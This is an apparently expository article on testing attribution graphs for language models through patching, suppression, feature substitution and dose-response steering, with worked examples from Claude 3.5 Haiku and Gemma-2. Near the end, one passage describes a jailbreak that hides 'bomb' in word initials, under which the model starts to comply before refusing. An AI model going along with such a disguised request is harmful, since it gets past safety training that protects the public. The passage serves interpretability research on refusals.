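With a shorter range, the result can differ from the edge weight. If the researcher fixes only MLP 1 in the example, C's activation falls to 0 instead of 2, because MLP 2 stops writing B. The measurement includes this knock-on effect, which could have been different in the original model.

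Suppose a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C makes some word more likely. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, so the evidence comes from whether C and the word's probability also change. Those changes depend on what the original MLPs do once B's input is gone.

The range must end before the layer where B writes. Otherwise the researcher has fixed B's contribution in advance, and no change can reach C through B. Even then, a drop in C is only a partial test, because some of it may come from A's direct edge to C. A change in the output that matches the prediction is better evidence, provided A has little direct effect on the output.

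### Where the patched range ends

In constrained patching, moving the end of the range changes the result even when the feature and the steering factor stay the same. The original version of the example, which works as the graph shows, gives:

| Last layer in the range | MLPs free to respond | Logit after ablating A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | None | 6 | 0 |

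When the range ends at layer 1, both paths from A to the logit are open. Extending it to layer 2 blocks the path through B, and extending it to layer 3 also blocks the path through C. With the range at layer 3, the researcher has fixed every MLP output in the model, so A could affect the logit only through a direct edge, and it has none.

Ameisen and colleagues applied this reasoning to the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group. In the graph, the features for the word "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through three groups of later features:

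- features for saying a word with A in second place
- features for saying a word that starts with DA
- features for saying "DAG" itself

All three groups are in layer 13 or later. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the end of the range approached the last layer.

They steered each "Analytics" feature negatively by a large factor over a range of layers. The range always started at layer 1, and they varied the layer where it ended.

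Extending such a range takes in more of the layers that the "Analytics" features write to, which can strengthen the intervention, but it also fixes more of the MLPs that would have responded, which weakens it. Up to layer 12, the features that pass on the effect are all still free to change, so extending the range does little to weaken the intervention. From layer 13 on, each extra layer blocks some of those features.

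Some fading towards the end of the sweep is inevitable, even with a wrong graph, because once the range covers every layer, no MLP can respond and only the direct effect on the logit remains. The layer where the fading starts is more informative. If the features that matter were in layer 8 rather than where the graph places them, the effect should start to shrink around layer 8. A sweep can therefore test whether the graph is right about where an effect passes through the model, which a single range can't do.

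For the other experiments on this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues needed one range per supernode and chose the end layer that lowered the logit most. This is reasonable if the aim is to capture as much of a feature's effect as possible. But the CLT has 17 layers, so they may have picked the largest of up to 17 results, which will tend to make effects look bigger than a range chosen in advance would. Taking the end layer from the graph, such as layer 12 for "Analytics", would have avoided this. In a later test on many features, they always used the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they called arbitrary.

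Ending the range too early can leave some of the intended features unchanged, especially in a supernode whose members are many layers apart. For their Dallas experiment in Gemma-2 (2B), Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, so that the range ended late enough for all the features they changed to have an effect. One of the Texas features is in layer 20, and a range that stopped at layer 19 would have left it unchanged. However, with the longer range, none of the MLPs in layers 16 to 21 could respond to the loss of Texas, so the experiment tests what the layers after 21 do with the altered stream.

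### Frozen attention is a separate choice

The patched range determines which MLPs can respond, but researchers also have to decide whether attention heads can change where they attend. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed at their values from the unaltered run throughout these experiments, even in the layers after the patched range, where the MLPs were free to respond. Their constrained patching therefore never becomes full free propagation, even when the range is short.

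A head with a frozen pattern still works. It moves the altered information between tokens, but in the recorded proportions.

Suppose that A and B are on an earlier token than C, and that an attention head in layer 3 brings their contributions to C with a weight of 1. Ablating A with constrained patching over layers 1 and 2 still gives a logit of 4 if the attention pattern is frozen. But suppose the head attended to that token partly because of A, and its weight drops to 0.5 when A is ablated. If the pattern is free to change while the same MLP outputs stay fixed, C receives only half of B's contribution, and the logit falls to 2.

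The graph's edges use the recorded attention patterns, so the result with frozen attention is the one to compare with the graph. Letting attention respond better shows what the feature does in the model as a whole. When the experiment is run both ways, any difference between the results must come from changes in the attention patterns. If a researcher runs only the version where attention can respond and the result disagrees with the graph, the cause could be a wrong edge or an effect that the graph never included.

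The word "National" in the acronym prompt may be such a case. It has very little influence on "DAG" in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. Suppressing its features with attention frozen can't test this, because the effect would be small whether or not they are right.

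## Suppression experiments on single prompts

One simple test of a graph is to suppress one of its supernodes and check that the expected features become less active while the others stay steady. Ameisen and colleagues did this on three prompts. They used the 18-layer research model for an invented acronym and a fact about Michael Jordan. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum 36 + 59 because its features were clearer, although they found the same structure in the smaller model.

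In each case they inverted every feature in a supernode, froze the attention patterns, and measured how the other supernodes and the model's answer changed.

### An invented acronym

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model answers "DAG" with 99% probability. The graph has a path for each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate a supernode called "say D_", which favours answers that start with D. "Analytics" activates "say _A", which favours answers with A as the second letter, and "Group" activates "say _G". These supernodes feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", which favour "DAG".

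If the graph is right, inverting the features for one word should lower the activation of the supernode for that word's initial. The "say DA_" supernode should respond to inverting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics". Ameisen and colleagues list the edges into one "say DA_" feature. The listed edges from "Digital" add up to about 0.16, those from "Analytics" to 0.25, and those from "Group" to almost nothing.

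The results fit this pattern. Inverting each word's features lowered the supernode for its initial, and "say DA_" responded to both of the words that should affect it. However, inverting "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the answer. The same was true of the single "say _A" feature, which needed a much stronger intervention.

Inverting "Group" cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The graph implies that the model should lose the G but keep the D and the A, and Ameisen and colleagues found these answers in its place:

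| Answer | Probability after inverting "Group" |
|---|---|
| ADA | 85% |
| DAM | 4% |
| DAN | 3% |
| DA | 2% |
| DAQ | 1% |
| DAG | 1% |

All the new answers contain "DA", but the most likely one doesn't start with it. Someone relying on the label "say DA_" would have wrongly predicted "DAM" or "DAN" as the top answer. The feature's output weights give a better forecast. Among the tokens that one "say DA_" feature promotes, "ada" ranks first and "dag" tenth. The experiment supports the feature's role in the graph but shows that the label is too narrow.

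### Two paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path in the graph starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that make sports in general, including football, more likely as the answer. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and leads to a "basketball discussion" supernode, which makes "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely.

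The graph shows "Michael Jordan" and "sport" affecting the answer through parallel paths. They could instead act in series, with one supernode affecting the answer by activating the other. Suppressing either supernode would lower the answer in both cases, so researchers also have to measure the supernode they didn't suppress. If "Michael Jordan" worked through "sport", suppressing "Michael Jordan" would lower "sport" as well, whereas with parallel paths "sport" should stay about the same. Researchers have to run the test in both directions, because either supernode could depend on the other.

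Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other supernode, and concluded that the paths are parallel. Suppressing "basketball discussion" also had a large effect on the logit, as expected if that supernode is an intermediate step toward the answer. They describe the intervention as "ablating" the supernodes, but the heading on their plot gives the factor as −1, which is inversion.

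The small effect on the other supernode is weaker evidence than it seems, because the order of the words and layers made it likely in advance. "Michael Jordan" comes before "sport" in the prompt, and attention only carries information forward, so no intervention at "sport" can change features on "Michael Jordan". In the other direction, the graph lists two "sport" features that feed a basketball feature. Both read at layer 1, which has the model's first MLP, so suppressing "Michael Jordan" cannot affect them through an earlier MLP's output.

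A harder test would compare supernodes further along, where the two paths could interfere with each other. Suppressing "sport" should lower "say a sport" much more than "basketball discussion", and suppressing "Michael Jordan" should do the reverse. The graph doesn't keep the paths entirely separate, though. In the published list of edges into one basketball feature, those from the "Michael Jordan" supernode add up to about 0.30 and those from "sport" to about 0.05, so a small drop in that feature after suppressing "sport" would be consistent with the graph.

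If each path could produce "basketball" without the other, suppressing only one would have little effect on the answer. The effect was large, so the model seems to need both paths, one to make the answer a sport and the other to determine which sport.

Hanna and colleagues ran a related test on a Spanish version of the prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", in Gemma-2 (2B). Their graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. Normally the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they suppressed the Spanish features, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". Only the language changed, not the topic, so the separation is visible in the output without measuring any features. But this is a single sampled continuation, and their case study doesn't include the opposite test of suppressing basketball while keeping the Spanish.

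### Adding 36 and 59

Addition gives the clearest of the three results. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has one path for the final digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. In the first, features for a number ending in 6 (_6) and a number ending in 9 (_9) activate a feature for that pair (_6 + _9), which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. In the second, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums around 92. The two paths combine in a feature for sums ending in 95.

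Ameisen and colleagues call features such as _6 + _9 lookup table features, and there is a mathematical reason to expect them. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. If h(a, b) is the preactivation for a pair of final digits, and each digit makes its own separate contribution, then

h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. Suppose a feature is above its threshold for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, which both end in 5. Then it must also be above its threshold for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which don't. No feature can therefore go straight from the separate digits to "the sum ends in 5". The model needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs.

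The labels are also more reliable here than on the other prompts, because the researchers could plot each feature's activation over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and didn't have to guess its meaning from samples of text. When they relied on text samples, they made many mistakes, such as taking a _6 + _9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

They then inverted the supernodes one at a time. (The text describes setting each to the negative of its original value, though the heading on the plot of the results gives a factor of −2.) The two halves of the graph came apart as predicted:

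| Suppressed input features | What fell | What stayed mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Final digit (_6 or _9) | _6 + _9, sums ending in 5, sums ending in 95 | The size path, including sums around 92 |
| Approximate size (near 30 or near 59) | Size lookup features, sums around 92, sums ending in 95 | The final-digit path |

This is better evidence for separate paths than the Michael Jordan result because it includes features well downstream of the inputs. The features for sums ending in 5 and sums around 92 are both active at the "=" sign, where information about both numbers is available, so suppressing one path could easily have disturbed the other.

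Suppressing _6 also changed the answer, with Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answering 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining final digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing _9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

The paper is right to be cautious about the "adding a digit to itself" rule. The graph predicts that the answer will stay in roughly the right range and lose its correct final digit, which fits both 98 and 91, but it doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, the rule would match at least one of two results by chance about 21% of the time, so one success and one failure is poor support for it.

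Suppressing later features made the model's predictions less certain. Inverting the _6 + _9 feature spread them over a range of about 5. Inverting the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider band, perhaps because the feature for sums around 92 was still active.

These results are stronger evidence that the model handles the final digit and the size separately than that it adds with lookup tables. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, a structure that attribution graphs don't seem to recover. A model that adds this way could also handle the final digit and the size separately. Suppressing _6 might then damage the part of the helix that encodes the final digit, and the same features would become less active.

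### Why intermediate features matter

A changed answer is weak evidence by itself, because a large enough change to almost any part of the residual stream would make "DAG" less likely, whether or not the graph was right about the acronym. The addition result is convincing because the suppression damaged one path and left the other intact, whereas general damage to the model would have damaged both.

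Measuring intermediate features also helps locate where a prediction fails, which the answer alone can't do. Suppose a researcher suppresses _6 and the answer stays at 95. If the feature for sums ending in 5 has become less active, the model must have another way to get the final digit. If it hasn't, the mistake is earlier in the graph, in the link between _6 and that feature.

When attention is frozen, direct effects are almost guaranteed. This makes the main acronym result somewhat weaker evidence, because the graph connects "Digital" to "say D_" directly, mostly through attention heads. The effects on "say DAG" and the answer are more informative. In the addition case, suppressing _6 lowers _6 + _9 almost automatically, but the fall in the later sum features depends more on how the original MLPs respond.

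The answer must also change, because later layers may not use the intermediate features. The result is therefore strongest when features along the path become less active, features off the path change little, and the answer changes in a way that fits both.

### What picking the largest effect can hide

Ameisen and colleagues checked mainly the direction of each effect, and they typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Together, these choices can make a wrong graph look right. The three-feature example shows how. The table gives the drop in the logit after ablating A with constrained patching, for a model that works as the graph shows and for the two that don't:

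| Last layer in the range | Graph is right | B doesn't need A | The logit doesn't need B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Largest drop | 6 | 2 | 6 |

A researcher who keeps only the largest drop gets 6 both when the graph is right and when the logit doesn't need B. The layer 2 result would distinguish these cases, since the graph predicts 2 and the second faulty model gives 6, but taking the maximum discards that result.

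The other faulty model gives a largest drop of 2 instead of 6. The researcher would catch the mistake if they had predicted the size of the drop. If they had predicted only that the logit would fall, all three models would pass.

Choosing the range by its effect on the answer does less to weaken the evidence from the pattern among intermediate features, because the range that hurts "DAG" the most is not especially likely to leave the right supernodes unchanged. But it makes effect sizes hard to compare. If suppressing "Digital" hurts the answer more than suppressing "Analytics", the difference may be due to the different ranges used in the two experiments.

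Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their validation as "very coarse" and say that a graph should ideally predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

### Chosen prompts and hand-made groups

The three prompts are not a random sample. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where the interesting part of the computation isn't in how the model directs its attention. In many other cases it was, they say, and their graphs were essentially useless as a result. Selecting cases this way is sensible when developing a method, but it makes three successes weak evidence of how often a graph would pass on an arbitrary prompt.

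*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompts on which ablating practically all of the most active transcoder features left the output unchanged. The paper suggests this happened because the reconstruction error carried some of the relevant information. The experiment chose features by how active they were and how they occurred together, without using an attribution graph, so it did not test one. But the result suggests that the clear effects in the three cases may not be typical.

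The supernodes are another source of flexibility. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features because their edges in the graph were similar, and they generally wanted the members of a group to push later features in the same direction. Such groups are likely to produce cleaner results than individual features would. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Its inclusion is defensible if it helps to identify Jordan on this prompt, but inverting the whole group can't show whether it does, because a supernode could pass the test even if several of its members contributed nothing.

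It would help to suppress a supernode's features one at a time, and to group features by a fixed rule chosen before the experiment. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work of making supernodes. An automatic rule could still group features badly, but researchers couldn't adjust the groups from prompt to prompt to suit the expected result.

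## Substitution experiments on single prompts

Suppressing a supernode usually makes the original answer less likely, but almost any large disturbance would do the same. In a substitution, researchers suppress one supernode and activate another, which lets them predict a specific new answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to "Austin" through an intermediate step that represents Texas, then replacing the Texas supernode with a Georgia one should change the answer to "Atlanta", which general damage would rarely produce.

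To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose "Austin" would become less likely 95% of the time if the graph is right, and 90% of the time if the intervention merely damages the model. Seeing that drop multiplies the odds in favour of the graph by 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose the swap would produce "Atlanta" 80% of the time if the graph is right, but only 2% of the time if the intervention merely damages the model. Seeing "Atlanta" multiplies the odds by 40.

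The factor of 40 assumes a single run with settings chosen beforehand. If a researcher tries ten strengths and keeps the best result, damage has ten chances to produce "Atlanta". If those chances were independent, damage would produce it at least once 18% of the time, and the odds would rise by a factor of 5.5 at most. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar answers, so trying ten probably weakens the evidence less than this.

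The researcher also has to name the answer in advance. Suppressing _6 in 36 + 59 made the model confidently answer 98, but nobody had predicted that answer.

### Taking features from a donor prompt

The replacement features come from a second prompt, the donor, which should differ from the first only in the part to be replaced. For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues used "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". Its graph has California features where the Dallas graph has Texas features. The swap then takes four steps:

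1. Run the donor prompt and record the activations of the California features.
2. On the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to a negative multiple of their own activations.
3. Set the California features, which are normally silent there, to a positive multiple of their donor activations. This multiple is the strength of the replacement.
4. Let the later layers of the original model respond, and read off the answer.

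The token position is usually easy to choose, because the two prompts match almost word for word. Choosing the layers takes more judgment. Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching, so they had to decide where the patched range of layers ended. Strength is most open to tuning, because the graphs don't specify it.

### Texas and five other places

Claude 3.5 Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with five other places, setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal value each time:

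| Replacement | City in the donor prompt | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The researchers could predict all five answers from the graph and some geography. They had to adjust the strength of the intervention, because the three places outside the United States needed a stronger one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a computation about a U.S. state. Still, two strengths were enough for all five places, which leaves less room for tuning than a separate strength for each would.

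In the suppression experiments on the same prompt, with Texas at −2 and nothing put in its place, "Austin" fell to 6% and no other answer rose above 11%. The new answers therefore came from the injected features.

Suppressing Dallas instead of Texas gave "Albany" at 34% and "Sacramento" at 33%. So "Sacramento" is one of the model's default answers when information about the state is lost. This makes the California swap the least informative of the five, despite its 97%. The default answer can differ, though. In a Dallas example from Neuronpedia, suppressing Texas gave "Albany", while adding a California feature from outside the graph gave "Sacramento". Of the five swaps, the one that gave "Constantinople" is the hardest to explain as an accident, because the question still asks for the capital of a state.

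The swaps don't show how much of the normal answer depends on Texas. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", and a multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues describes similar shortcuts in Gemma-2 (2B). The Dallas features stay active during a swap, so the shortcut still pushes the model towards "Austin". Setting Texas to −2 rather than 0 may both remove Texas's contribution and cancel the shortcut's.

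### Operation, operand and language

The place swaps change one part of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to change three parts separately, using the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations. In their graphs, one group of features represents the operation (finding an antonym), another represents the operand ("small"), and a third represents the language of the answer.

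The three languages appeared to share much of the machinery, since 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent groups were active on all three prompts. If those groups are labeled correctly, features taken from an English donor should also work in French and Chinese. The researchers took synonym features from 'A synonym of "small" is "' and heat features from the antonym prompt with "hot" in place of "small".

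| Part replaced | Token | Factor for originals | Strength of replacements | Answer to English prompt | Answer to French prompt | Answer to Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | Last | −5 | 6 | little | minuscule | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | "small" | −0.5 | 1.5 | cold | froid | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | Last | −5 | 6 | Chinese for "big" | big | grand |

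All nine runs gave an answer with the predicted meaning in the predicted language. The prediction did not always specify the exact word, so "petit" would have counted as a success in French, as "minuscule" did.

The operand swap is the most convincing of these experiments. It needed only 1.5 times the donor activation, and the researchers chose the features by their influence in the graph because many features seemed simply to respond to the words "small" and "hot". The model also answered "cold", the opposite of the concept they had inserted, whereas features that merely promoted related words should have favoured "hot" at least as much.

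The operation swap needed a much stronger intervention. The answer changed at about 4 times the donor activation in all three languages, and the researchers went up to 6 times, which they call unnatural. The features for saying "large" fell to 20% of their normal activation or less.

Suppressing the antonym features might also be enough to explain this result, because the model still represents the concept "small", which alone could favour words like "little". A run that suppressed the antonym features and added nothing would show whether the synonym features were needed. Adding the synonym features does at least differ from suppressing the antonym features, because their decoder vectors are not simply opposites. The lowest inner product between the synonym and antonym vectors was only slightly negative.

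No one could have predicted this result from the graph's edges alone. Lindsey and colleagues found that the antonym features seem to act on "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect their graphs leave out. The swap therefore supports their interpretation of what the features do more than it supports any edge in the graph.

The shared features should have stayed steady in the language swaps, and they mostly did. But changing English to Chinese reduced two of the shared groups to 65% and 76% of their normal activation. The parts of the computation are separate enough to replace one at a time, but they are not completely independent.

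### Planned rhymes

A swap can also test when a model chooses a word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph had features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line, which suggested that the model had candidate endings before it started writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

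The graph thus includes a runner-up, so even suppressing features can test a specific prediction. With the line written as far as "starving", setting the "rabbit" features to −10 times their normal value raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%. When the model had written only "His hunger was", the same suppression led it to continue with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

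The prediction was less accurate when the model wrote the whole line from scratch. Over 500 samples, the share of lines ending in "rabbit" fell from 22% to 2%, but the share ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%. The share ending in "it" rose most, from 34% to 44%.

For a true substitution, the researchers suppressed both planned words and injected "green", using a feature from another poem. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model would have little reason to choose it otherwise. Their results depended on how much of the line was already in place:

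- **Line written as far as "starving".** The factors were −15 for the planned words and 15 times a reference maximum for "green". The likeliest endings were "green" (17%), "gremlin green" (14%) and "rat's green" (10%).
- **Whole line still to write.** The factors were −10 and 5. The model ended 73% of its lines with "green". With the planned words suppressed and nothing injected, the commonest ending was "it", at 30%.

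The swap worked better, and with a weaker intervention, when the model could still write a line to suit the new ending, as expected if the planned word also shapes the words before it. But the intervention was still strong and may have disrupted more than the plan. The published sample lines from both whole-line runs with "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed begin in lower case, for example "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", while the samples from the unaltered model begin with a capital.

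The position test is better evidence for planning. The researchers applied the "green" swap at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break. A feature that simply promoted the word "green" should have worked at least as well at the last token before the answer. The graph had identified the line break beforehand, so the researchers were testing a prediction rather than searching for the position with the largest effect.

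### Twenty-five poems

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, the figure probably covers both words in every poem, which would be 35 successes in 50 trials. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 81%.

Chance can't explain a rate like that. The original lines shown in the paper end in words such as "night" and "might", and few poems would end in "rabbit" unprompted. However, the scoring may have been generous, since one of the lines the paper presents as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

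The test is also better evidence of what the model can do with a plan than of how often it makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. If the 25 poems were typical, the injections succeeded more often than the researchers found natural plans. The model may therefore use an injected plan even in a poem where it wouldn't have made one, although the transcoder may also have missed some of the model's plans. Hanna and Ameisen have since tested Qwen-3 models for planning on many more prompts.

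### An addition feature in a journal citation

The lookup swap needed the weakest intervention. The _6 + _9 feature from the addition prompt also activates on some citations, including "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes as 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last two digits come from 36 + 59, the same sum as in the addition prompt.

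If the feature supplies the final digit, replacing it with one for _9 + _9 should change the year to 1998, since 9 + 9 = 18. The researchers set the original to −1 and the replacement to 1:

| Year | Unaltered model | _6 + _9 suppressed (−2) | _6 + _9 replaced by _9 + _9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 1995 | 98.6% | under 2% | 18.2% |
| 1997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| 1998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |

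Suppression alone favoured 1997, which nothing in the graph suggested, while the replacement favoured the year the arithmetic predicts. The original answer kept 18% in the replacement run, perhaps because the suppression was weaker than in the middle column. A run with _6 + _9 at −1 and nothing added would be a closer comparison.

### Activating features without suppressing any

Some experiments only add features. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku normally responds that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit this kind of response. Activating them on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

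In the reverse experiment, activating the features for unknown names on the same question about Michael Jordan did not make the model decline to answer, contrary to what the graph implied. Lindsey and colleagues say such failures were uncommon in their case studies, but that graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published swaps come from that quarter, so swaps would probably succeed less often on arbitrary prompts.

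Another injection experiment used a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) in which the user hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asks how to make one. The model spells out the word and begins to comply before it refuses. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected "bomb" with the request to make one. They found that activating a "make a bomb" feature from later in the response on the spelled-out word, at 10 times its later value, could make the model refuse immediately.

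The researchers then tried other early features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts. Even at the most favorable strength tested, these features never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. The successful injection worked only when attention patterns were free to change, so a standard test with frozen attention would have missed its effect.

### Concept or answer?

The California features could have produced "Sacramento" in two ways. They might represent the state, which later layers map to its capital, or they might promote the word "Sacramento" directly because "California" and "Sacramento" often occur together in text. Only the first would show that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The Oakland prompt can't distinguish between these explanations because its answer is "Sacramento".

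The original graph suggests some of each. Its Texas features raise "Austin" through the features for saying "Austin", but they also have direct edges to the word. A donor supernode may contain a similar mixture, especially if its members are many layers apart. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for Dallas and Oakland by changing the city in the prompt, without changing any features. An online summary of the paper reports signs that early and late layers in Gemma-2 (2B) differ in what carries over from one prompt to another. This result is only descriptive, but it is a reason to test early and late donor features separately.

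A better control keeps the swap and changes the question:

| Question about the state containing Dallas | If the features represent California | If they promote "Sacramento" directly |
|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| What is its largest city? | Los Angeles | Sacramento |

The researcher should use the same features and strength for both questions, since retuning for the second would weaken the test. If the features do some of both, "Los Angeles" should be the most likely answer, but "Sacramento" should also become more likely than usual. The size of that increase would indicate how much the features promote "Sacramento" directly.

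The original prompt allows a similar test. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas" 66% of the time. Suppressing them during the California swap should therefore make the model answer "California" if the donor features represent the state, and "Sacramento" if the donor features promote that answer.

The rhyme experiments already include something close to this control. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the original rhyme and injected features for words that rhyme with "ee". The most likely ending to "His hunger was like a starving" became "chimpanzee", at 42%. When the model wrote the whole line, the most common ending was "glee", at 14%. The same injected features led to different words in different contexts, both with the "ee" sound. When the researchers only suppressed the original rhyme features, the most likely endings to the half-written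 line were "jaguar" and "cobra".

Testing the lookup features requires a sum whose result is not the final answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its graph includes a lookup feature for 4 + 5. Replacing that feature with one for 4 + 4 should give 24 if later layers use the result of the sum, and 8 if the feature mainly promotes its own total as the output.

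## Dose-response experiments and unnatural activations

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering factors as somewhat ad hoc, and most of the interventions above used only one or two strengths. A dose-response experiment repeats an intervention at many strengths and plots the result against strength. The curve can show whether the effect is proportional to strength, where it starts and levels off, whether it reverses, and when the model's output becomes incoherent.

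The three-feature example, in which A is active at 4 and the logit is 6, shows how much the extra points can add. Suppose a researcher multiplies A by a steering factor M, using constrained patching over layers 1 and 2. The graph predicts a logit of 4 + 2M until M reaches −2, where C switches off. Now take the earlier faulty model, in which the last MLP layer ignores B and adds 1.5 × A to the logit, but never less than zero:

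| Steering factor on A | Graph's prediction | Logit if the last layer ignores B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 (no change) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only a dose of −2 would get exactly the predicted result, even though the model doesn't work as the graph shows. Milder doses show the difference, because the predicted slope is 2 and the model's actual slope is 6. Strong doses are less informative here because both logits have already reached zero.

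### Curves that turn back

The probability of a word can rise and then fall as the dose increases, even if every logit changes in a straight line. Let α be the strength, sᵢ the slope of word i's logit, and pᵢ its probability. Then

d(log pᵢ)/dα = sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ

The sum is the average slope of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word gains probability only while its slope is above that average. Raising α moves probability towards words with high slopes, which raises the average until it exceeds every slope except the highest.

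For example, suppose three words have starting logits of 5, 0 and −6, which rise with α at slopes of 0, 2 and 3. The second word has a probability of 0.7% at α = 0, 84% at α = 4 and 12% at α = 8. Its probability falls at the end because the third word's logit overtakes its own, even though its own logit keeps rising.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified transformer, the probability of most words rises and then falls as steering strength increases. They found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. Words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths at which the target is likely but the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. A drop in the probability of "Sacramento" at a very high dose of California would therefore be poor evidence against the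 graph on its own. Logits are easier than probabilities to compare with a graph's predictions.

Other reversals reflect a real change in what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is much like a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input instead of predicting an MLP layer's output. In a small Qwen3 model they added vectors of length up to 1,000 to a residual stream whose average length was 1,577. Two of their features gave these curves:

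| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature works roughly like a dial, but turning the disclaimer feature either up or down makes disclaimers rarer. At a strength of 500, the model replaced them with a contemplative voice, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". A third feature, for metaphysical questions, also seemed to reverse at 1,000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore call a reversal a change of mode only if the text stays coherent.

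Even the disclaimer result only partly meets that standard, because most answers repeated phrases at a strength of 500. A feature in Gemma-2 (2B) is a cleaner example. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share using a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the variety of words stayed normal. A single test would have confirmed the label "AI disclaimer" and missed the shift to "we".

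### Why ablation is often too weak

Inverting the single "say _A" feature in the acronym graph had little effect on "DAG", but steering it at a factor of −5 had a visible effect. To explain the weak effect of inversion, Ameisen and colleagues point to the supernode's small size and its indirect route to the answer through "say DA_".

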